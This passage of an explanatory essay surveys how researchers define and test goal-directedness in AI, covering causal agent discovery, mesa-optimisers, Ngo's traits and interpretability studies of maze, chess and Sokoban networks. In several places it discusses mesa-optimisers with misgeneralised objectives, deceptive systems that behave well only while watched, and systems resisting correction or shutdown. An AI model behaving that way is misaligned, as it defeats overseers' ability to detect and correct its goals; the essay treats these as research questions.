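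With this step size, not every first guess works, although Flint says that any number will do. A guess of −1 converges to the negative root, −1.414. A guess of 100 becomes about −3,899 after one step, and then the numbers grow without limit. This supports Flint's point elsewhere in the essay that every basin of attraction has an edge.

The definition counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimising system, so it would also count the pendulum. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions of this kind include very simple systems, although optimisation interests people because it is in some way surprising or impressive. Flint accepts that the ball is an optimising system and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from changes in its position or speed, but a fence across the slope stops it. If a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom is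 added, the system as a whole can recover from the fence too. A few small changes to the robot's memory would also make it take the ball somewhere else, while generally no tiny change to a ball and a valley would do that. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

These measures give little information about what has the goal. Flint counts the tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, and it makes no sense to ask which part is optimising and which is being optimised.

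### Discovering agents by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Flint's proposal leaves open which part of the system is the agent, and that Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents with devices considers only what a system actually does. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money.

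Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses left or right (D), ends up in one of the outer squares (X), and either gets the cheese or doesn't (U). Within a single run the causes form a chain:

D → X → U.

The mouse lands where it chose to go with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses to go right, it therefore gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The table shows this probability for four pairs of values of p and q, starting with the pair used in the paper.

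| Lands where it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had time to learn the settings, goes right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. Kenton and colleagues draw this as a second set of arrows, running from each setting to the mouse's decision rule:

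p → decision rule ← q.

These arrows point the opposite way from those in the first chain. The cheese's usual location comes last in the run, but it affects how the mouse chooses at the start.

To find the arrows, an experimenter takes each pair of variables in turn, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. The experimenter then separates what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. If the cheese turns up regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse does respond to changes in the cheese itself, but it stops responding if its choice no longer affects where it goes. If an arrow passes both checks, the variable at its start is something the agent values for its own sake and the variable at its end is a decision.

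The procedure's ability to tell final goals from instrumental ones is an advantage, because the measure of goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues propose can't always do this. But the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter had left out the cheese, the result would have been that the mouse valued being in a particular square.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation. Under weaker assumptions, it will still find decisions but may also identify some that aren't there. It also makes mistakes when agents are entangled, such as treating a person and a robot assistant with exactly the same goal as a single agent.

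The procedure can still correct an analysis that seems sound. Some researchers worried that a recommendation system might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposal was to score the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user as she was at the start, which seemed to remove any reason to change her. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

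All these experiments change the world around the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. In Flint's valley, something in the robot's memory records where the bottom is, while nothing in the ball does. An experimenter could overwrite that record and see whether the robot takes the ball to a new place, or damage the record slightly and see whether the robot restores it. A system that passed the second, harder test would worry anyone who hoped to correct its goal later.

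### Adapting in training and adapting in use

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would work that way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is frozen and won't adapt. A commenter on Shah's post similarly argued that creating a table of moves for noughts and crosses took goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed, and added that the goal need not be inside the AI system.

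Including the creation process makes the test easier to pass but can give the wrong goal. If sugar had been poisonous to our ancestors, natural selection would have given us no taste for it. The test therefore suggests, when applied to humans together with their evolution, that we eat in order to survive and have children. But a person who knows that cake is bad for her and eats it anyway has a goal of her own, which we can find only by testing her as she is now. Likewise, we can find a trained AI system's own goals only by testing the system as it is now, without including its training.

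A frozen system can still adapt if it receives information about the change. The minimax player runs the same code before and after the rules are reversed, and it plays differently only because the rules are part of its input. Its policy has changed if we count the rules as a setting of the world, but not if we count them as something it observes. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method in *Discovering Agents* because someone has to label the variables by hand, and in this case the result depends on how the rules are labelled.

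### Changes that nobody can make

The mouse has to run on the ice many times under each pair of settings before anyone can identify its rule. Engineers can run that many trials on a small program in a simulation, but few could afford to retrain a large language model for every change they wanted to test, and nobody can rerun the evolution of the rat. The number of trials also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 variables that take two values each, ruling out every possible arrow could require about 100 million comparisons, although Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that rely on stronger assumptions.

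We can simply tell people that the world has changed, but someone who carries on as before may not have understood or believed us. Similarly, Bernard Balleine found that rats trained to press a lever while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had already tasted the food while full. They seem to have been pursuing the food without knowing that they would no longer enjoy it, so an experimenter who took their pressing for a habit would have been wrong. The most obvious sign that a rat has noticed the change is the same change in behaviour that the test is meant to detect.

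Nobody can try every change, so it makes sense to pick those that would expose a particular rival explanation. If a program reaches a certain square in a maze, researchers can start it somewhere else to test whether it memorised the route. They can move the target to test whether the program always goes to that square whatever is there, and put up a wall to test whether it is following a simple rule about turning.

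However, a system can be prepared in advance for any list of changes short enough to write down. Noughts and crosses has eight lines of three. If completing each line can win, lose or have no effect, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of the rules. A table covering them all would need fewer than 40 million entries, which would fit easily on a phone. It would pass every test that changes only which lines win or lose, including Shah's. Anyone who still says the table isn't trying to win must base that on something other than how it plays.

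## Attributing a goal because of what is inside the system

The minimax player and the table can play identically, but they choose their moves differently. Under a structural definition, whether a system has a goal depends on how it works inside.

Researchers also have practical reasons to look inside a system when attributing a goal to it. An incompetent system may pursue a goal so badly that its behaviour doesn't reveal the goal. A deceptive system could act as if it had a different goal for as long as anyone was watching. And nobody can observe the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet, although its designers may know roughly how it will work.

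### Optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known structural definition. It calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The minimax player is an optimiser because it searches through continuations and its code defines what counts as a win. The table is more like the paper's example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching.

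Training is also a search through the possible settings of a neural network, and it can produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

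They distinguish this internal objective from the one an observer would infer from behaviour. By Shah's construction, even a bottle cap has an inferred objective, which is to do whatever bottle caps do.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo calls the definition a promising start but raises two objections. First, "explicitly represented" is unclear, because people have goals but it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Second, the definition doesn't separate planners from systems that only do local search. Someone planning a journey can compare routes without taking any of them, whereas local search, such as gradient descent, improves a guess by small steps, as Flint's square-root program does. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

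### Six traits

Ngo instead lists abilities that make a system goal-directed. Each comes in degrees, and he offers the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition.

| Trait | What a system with it does | What lacking it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A sophisticated model of physics that leaves out itself and its outputs |
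| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answering system that only considers plans for solving one subproblem after another |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are distant or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, nearby events |
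| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses conflict with her considered aims |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plan when circumstances change | An agent that makes one plan and repeats it regardless |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation program is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo counts a system as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the traits. He thinks they develop only if training selects for them, so a system could answer questions that no human can and still have none of them.

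The alignment researcher Adam Shimi objected that planning, consequentialism and self-awareness together describe an optimiser without calling it one. A system that chooses the best plan still needs some standard of what is best, and the list doesn't explain where that standard is. Ngo replied that his account requires the system to represent how good its choices are, but not the objective behind them. For example, a shopper may see that one coat suits her better than another without being able to say what she wants from a coat. Ngo wasn't sure how much of an improvement this was.

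A looser structural proposal starts from a clear case, a planner that represents some future state and acts to bring it about, like Ngo's architect with the ideal cathedral. Any system that relevantly resembles this planner then counts as having goals. People can qualify even if no one finds an explicit objective in their brains, but the proposal depends heavily on which resemblances are relevant. Requiring only that a system end up in the represented state would include the table, while requiring it to list and score its plans would exclude most people most of the time. A more useful requirement is that something inside the system represents the future state, and that changing this representation changes what the system tries to bring about. Researchers can test this on a neural network by editing the numbers it computes.

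### A maze and a chessboard

An early test of this kind used a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Using three distances in each maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to head for the cheese when the cheese was close, so they concluded that it had several goals and that the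 situation determined which one it pursued.

Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an image of the maze and choosing a move. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations in 128 grids, or channels, that correspond to the map of the maze. Eleven channels had high values where the cheese was. Replacing these channels with copies from a maze with the cheese in another place changed the network's most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation often made the network go to the matching part of the maze, but they couldn't get it to go everywhere, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any of their edits.

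Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal, but the channels could also be the network's record of where the cheese is. If you convince a mouse that the cheese is on the left, it goes left, but it still wants the cheese. The experiment also doesn't show that the network compares routes, so it isn't evidence of an optimiser in Hubinger's sense.

There is better evidence of looking ahead in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search program, using puzzles it had solved. They replaced its activations one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when the square was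 one where a later move in the solution would land. Cutting a connection that carried information back from the third move's square had a similar effect. They could also predict the third move with a probe, a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations.

They didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this depended heavily on the position.

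A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The network solved 23,601 puzzles under the same selection criteria. In the failed puzzles, all of Jenner's signs of look-ahead were present, and in 97.0% of them the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

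The correct move usually began a sacrifice or an attack, and the network usually chose a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed its activations away from concepts associated with safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safety had overridden the solution. Someone who inferred from the look-ahead that the unmodified network would play the winning move would have been wrong on every one of these puzzles.

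### Plans for pushing boxes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a game-playing network trained by trial and error without a built-in model of the game. The network performs three rounds of computation before each move. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

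Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the player would later enter it and from which side. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board, so they weren't simply computing the answers from the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. When the network had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait. In some levels, the arrows first followed a route that looked promising but didn't work, then switched to a longer one.

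To test whether these plans affected behaviour, they used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers.

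| What they tried to redirect | With the probe's patterns | With random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

The edits therefore did much more than disturb the network, although they redirected boxes less reliably. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the plan improved.

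*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds its plans. The researchers could read the plans without a probe, because certain channels were active on the squares where a box or the player would later move in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

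The network extends routes a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two routes are possible, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. With this change, the network solved a 40-by-40 board, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

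Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and that what it values differs harmlessly from its training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, so a longer route was worth less, but the path channels don't record this penalty. The network still tends to choose short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this fact to make it choose the longer of two routes.

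This is the best example so far of a trained network that fits Hubinger's definition, but it also shows why Ngo found "explicitly represented" difficult. The targets and the strength of each route can be read from the activations, but the preference for short routes can't, because it comes from how fast routes grow. Anyone who looked only for a stored objective would miss this part of what the network optimises.

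The network would also rate higher on some of Ngo's traits than on others. It plans, and in examples from Bush and colleagues it replans when walls appear or disappear, but its plans involve only the board. Because researchers knew the rules of Sokoban, they could guess which facts a plan would contain. Such guesses are harder to make for language models, although *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar decoder on an agent that moves through a grid.

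### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, then whatever its design, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an accurate model of its world. Experiments on a few networks could not establish such a general result.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, the agent must have at least two actions, and the chance that an action in a given state leads to a given result must never change. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every instruction with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the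 best chance any agent could have, so an agent with δ = 0 is optimal on these instructions.

Let P be the true chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can give the agent instructions and see how it responds can then estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose P is 1/2. A perfect agent for instructions of up to 51 steps reveals P to within 0.1. An agent guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success reveals P to within about 0.14. The error shrinks as the agent can follow longer instructions.

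The method is to offer the agent bets about its world. For example, a robot might have to try a sticky door ten times. Before it starts, it can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most r times, or press a blue one and succeed if the door opens more than r times. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect robot presses blue when r is 6, since the chance of more than six openings is about 65%. It presses red when r is 7, since the chance of more than seven is about 38%. An observer who sees it switch there can conclude that the door opens between roughly 65% and 74% of the time, without testing the door. More attempts at the door would narrow the range.

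Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A separate theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not contain a model at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that the result holds even if the agent can handle only goals that combine two subgoals.

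None of this shows that an agent has a goal of its own. The person asking the questions supplies the goals, and the result is a description of the world. Richens and colleagues contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour and a model of its world. They also say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

"Contain" has a weak meaning here too. The theorem depends only on how the agent responds to instructions, so a large enough table of instructions and responses would also contain a world-model. The robot would press the same buttons whether it calculated the odds or looked up the answer. The theorem connects ability with knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish the minimax player from the table.

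### Internal evidence for a behavioural definition

Shimi thinks we should define goal-directedness by behaviour and use knowledge of a system's insides to detect it. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he argues that people care about the concept because of what goal-directed systems might do, such as resisting correction. Even someone who wants a structural definition has to choose a structure that produces such behaviour. If a network contained a perfect planner that had no effect on its actions, like the unused world-model in Shah's example, finding the planner would be no reason to worry.

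Shimi follows Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires, so his view isn't behaviourism, which holds that we can do without them. He also doesn't think that watching a system is enough, because looking inside is probably the only practical way to find out what it would do in situations that nobody has tried. Its training data and learning algorithm may provide further clues. Leela's overridden solutions fit this view well. Leela did look ahead, but researchers had to follow the look-ahead all the way to the output to learn what the network would play.

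Shimi says his approach would fail if nobody could describe the relevant range of behaviour precisely, though he has seen no convincing argument that such a description is impossible. A commenter raised the harder problem that a goal-directed system could temporarily do anything it was physically capable of, for example to deceive people, so it is unclear which behaviour the definition could rule out. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it.

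That answer preserves the definition, because a deceptive system would still behave differently from a harmless one over its whole life. But it doesn't help anyone deciding whether to switch the system on. They would have to find the goal inside it before it acted, and Shimi wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception.

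## Where the tests disagree and whether a fact settles it

Someone who runs every test on a new system before deciding whether to switch it on might get conflicting results. A predictive test checks whether naming a goal is the best way to forecast what the system does. An adaptive test checks whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, and a structural test examines how it chooses internally. Trying all of them on familiar things shows where they disagree.

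### Nine systems under three tests

When a verdict in the table includes a person's name, that person reached it. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and a few are open to dispute.

The physicist Max Tegmark defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effects than by its causes. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that an agent must act according to a norm, so that its actions can succeed or fail by its own standard. Their definition is closest to the structural tests because it requires the standard to come from within the system.

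| System | Does a goal predict it best? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does it choose by a goal inside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicked ball | No. Tegmark: Newton's laws explain its flight more economically | No. A deflected ball stays off course | No. Nothing in it chooses |
| River | No. "Water runs downhill" also predicts the rivers that never reach the sea | No. It would run downhill whatever lay at the bottom | No. Nothing in it chooses |
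| Thermostat | Dennett: yes. Orseau and colleagues: borderline | Kenton and colleagues: only together with the process that created it | No search, though it stores a set temperature |
| Calculator | No. Arithmetic predicts its answers | No. It adds in the same way whatever people do with the sums | Ngo: it probably has none of the six traits |
| Route planner | Yes. "It picks the quickest route" is easier to use than its code | Yes, if the change shows up in its traffic data | Ngo: it weighs outcomes to a limited extent |
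| Growing tree | Unclear. "It seeks light" is no shorter than "its shaded side grows faster" | Flint: it recovers from disturbances but is not a goal-directed agent | No. It doesn't compare ways of growing |
| Person's tremor | No. Its rhythm predicts it | No. It carries on when it spills the drink | Barandiaran and colleagues: no, because nothing counts as success |
| Chess engine | Dennett: yes | Yes, on the board | Yes. It searches for high-scoring moves |
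| Company | Yes. "It wants profit" predicts its prices | Kenton and colleagues: yes, if it sets prices to make the most profit | Depends on how far its members follow one plan |

The ball, the calculator and the tremor clearly have no goal, while the chess engine clearly has one as long as the question is only about chess.

The person with the tremor does have goals. If her cerebellum is damaged, her hand may swing because she is reaching for a glass, as happened with the patients Rosenblueth and colleagues described. Her reaching has a goal but the swings don't, so whether we find a goal depends on which we count as the system.

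The river fails every test in the table but would pass Flint's adaptive test, which requires only that a system tends towards a small set of end states and recovers from disturbances. Rain that falls almost anywhere in a valley ends up at the river's mouth, and if a landslide blocks the river, the water rises until it can flow past. But if an engineer dug a channel to a desert, the water would flow there just as readily.

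The structural tests give different results for a thermostat. It doesn't search through plans, so it isn't an optimiser in Hubinger's sense. But it meets the looser requirement that editing an internal representation of the target should redirect the system, because turning its dial changes the stored setting and therefore the temperature it maintains.

The tests disagree in a different way about the route planner. It searches for the fastest route, so by Hubinger's definition it is as much an optimiser as the chess engine. By Ngo's list in *AGI safety from first principles*, it has at most a little of each trait. This better explains why nobody worries about route planners, whose searches never include options such as closing a road to other drivers to save their user five minutes.

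### Goals of groups

The traits on Ngo's list don't have to be in one brain or one neural network. He thinks that a group of AI systems trained mainly to cooperate could be goal-directed even if none of its members were, but that competition during training would make the group less coherent and might teach each member to seek influence over the others. A group can also be inflexible. If many systems contribute to a plan and only one carries it out, that one may be unable to rethink the plan when circumstances change.

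*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) considers people and AI agents together as one system. Its definition of "functional agency" requires, among other things, a way of choosing actions towards a given objective and a model of how actions lead to outcomes. If a company's board chose the strategy and its analysts made the forecasts, the company could meet both conditions without any one employee meeting both. The paper acknowledges that AI researchers use much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

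Tests based on prediction and on structure can have opposite results for a large group. Ngo points out that humans took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many individuals each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. An observer who assumed that humanity wanted to spread across the planet would have predicted a good deal of history correctly, but would not have found anyone who held that goal.

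Where a group's goal comes from affects how someone could change what the group does. If a company pursues profit because its director insists on it, a new director might be enough to change that. But if the pursuit comes from how managers, investors and competitors respond to one another, replacing any one person may change very little.

### Five requirements and an objection

In early 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goals, and drew from it five requirements for a definition of goal-directedness. They didn't necessarily share all the intuitions behind the requirements.

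- Restricted goals: the definition can't count every utility function as a goal.
- Explanation: the more goal-directed a system is, the better a goal should predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical account.
- Generalisation: a more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change.
- Far-sightedness: a more goal-directed system should have goals that reach further into the future.
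- Efficiency: a more goal-directed system should get to its goal faster. It needs only a minimal ability to reach the goal at all.

They found far-sightedness almost exclusively in writing about AI safety. Psychologists who study goals and habits don't require it, and neither does Dennett. Requiring it also changes the verdict on the chess engine, whose goal extends only to the end of the game. Efficiency is also a complicated criterion, because the researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed systems that choose at random among the best few per cent of actions. Such a system might still achieve its goal, with fewer side effects than one that always takes the best action.

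The two proposals judged most promising were Fernandez's idea that a system is goal-directed when we describe it most efficiently as maximising utility, and Kosoy's measure, which fits the efficiency requirement closely. If two policies have the same goal, the policy that scores higher on the measure also achieves more expected utility.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the whole method. He would start from the standard arguments about AI risk and look for a definition of goal-directedness that makes them work. If there isn't one, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news. Shah had a similar reservation about a draft. He thought its account of explanation captured what people mean by goals but was not much use for drawing conclusions about AI risk, which was his reason for wanting a definition.

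Shimi and his colleagues replied that it would be extremely hard to show that no definition could make the arguments work. They preferred to make the common intuitions precise and then check whether the arguments still worked. Shimi had also tried working backwards from Omohundro's claim that an AI would improve itself, but he could derive only the intuition he had started with, that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal. Kokotajlo answered that a serious but failed search for a suitable definition would be better evidence against the arguments than a definition built from what other people seem to mean.

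A commenter then questioned whether the two methods differ, arguing that intuitions drawn only from humans would probably miss something important, while intuitions about superintelligent machines already come from the arguments about risk. Shimi conceded that the distinction had been looking increasingly doubtful.

Kokotajlo's method has the advantage of avoiding disputes that don't affect the argument about dangerous AI, such as whether a thermostat has a goal. But someone who picks a definition to make an argument valid can easily build the conclusion into it, for example by defining a goal-directed system as one that resists being switched off. That would make the argument valid but leave open whether any system fits the definition.

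Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that "agent" still has no standard meaning, and treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions on which systems differ by degree. They quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for the user, and Anthropic's definition of them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Neither definition requires the system to have a goal of its own.

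### The argument that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a better test could settle such disputes, because they think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument comes to this:

1. Every test of goal-directedness examines either what a system does or what is inside it.
2. Testing behaviour requires an exact statement of the goal and a formal model of the agent in its surroundings. Outside toy examples, researchers can supply neither.
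3. Testing the inside requires goals to leave recognisable traces there, and in general they don't.
4. A score therefore reveals how well a chosen model fits the system, and not an objective property of the system.

They use the example of a mouse that wants cheese to show how hard it is to state a goal exactly. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, today or tomorrow, with or without olives. It might only want to stop being hungry. It is also unclear whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. An observer can always add a further detail to the description, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions.

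However, an experimenter can answer many of these questions by swapping the cheese for another kind, or feeding the mouse beforehand, and seeing what it does. The remaining questions are about differences that would never affect the mouse's behaviour, and it isn't obvious that a goal has to settle those. A climber at the summit is clearly on the mountain, even though nobody can say exactly where the mountain begins.

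The formal model also has a problem when the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching hard looks no more goal-directed than one that is wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard consider this kind of problem fairly easy to fix. One proposal is to establish first what a system can do, then measure how fully it uses that ability for the task. With an adaptive test, an even simpler fix is to put cheese in the maze.

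Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice competing for the same cheese is harder. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the smell, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the rival expects the first mouse to do, which depends on what the rival thinks the first mouse believes. Methods for analysing such situations exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that when a phenomenon resists measurement, the modelling framework may be inadequate, rather than the phenomenon absent. This counts against their conclusion, because there can be a fact about what a mouse believes even if calculating it would take too much computation.

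They argue against internal tests on the grounds that different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without anything in its head that stands for cheese. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and infer that an animal can reach its goal without representing it explicitly.

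They tested the idea by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which task it had learned. Neither this classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded.

The experiment is weak evidence for that. A network that sorts points is about as likely to have a goal as a calculator is. Even if a thousand networks have no code in common, researchers may still find a goal in one of them. Bush and colleagues did something close to this when they read a Sokoban network's plans from its activations and redirected the network by editing those activations.

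Rajcic and Søgaard's practical advice is milder than their title. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. They also suggest putting AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and observing how persistent behaviour develops, without first deciding which goals to look for.

### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adapt Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition into four conditions. For each condition, they argue, an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets it. Together these choices form a "reference frame".

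An agent must have a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, the agent can include the whole network or only the last few layers, and this choice can change the best policy.

It must also be the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over could count as performing the action of falling, though it seems better to attribute the action to the ball and its operator. To decide such cases formally, an observer has to choose which causes and effects to include, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

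A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description of something that wants 20 degrees, and a rock fits the description of something that wants to convince everyone it is a rock. To conclude that neither has a goal, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the agent must eventually respond differently to the same input.

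Abel and colleagues call each of these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. The argument shows that a question like "Is this an agent?" is incomplete until these choices are specified. But once they are specified, the answer need not be up to the observer. For example, a train passenger is motionless relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts about her.

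Under the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, anyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same score once the environment, the decisions to explain and a candidate goal are specified. A mouse may get the highest possible score for the goal of reaching the cheese and zero for the goal of reaching a warm corner, with no contradiction. An observer who has only a record of the mouse's runs can estimate the score, and the estimate approaches the true value as the record grows.

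The comparison with the train is limited because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting a verdict when the agent's boundary or the variables change. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain, which would be a return to Dennett's approach.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a condition meant to avoid depending on the observer's candidate goals. A system with agency must irreversibly transform the information it receives and be able to adapt this transformation over time. A calculator loses information, since 7 could come from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, but it would fail the condition because its way of adding never changes. The condition can only rule out agency, because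 it is necessary but perhaps not sufficient. An observer must still decide where the system ends and which changes count as adaptation.

### Real patterns

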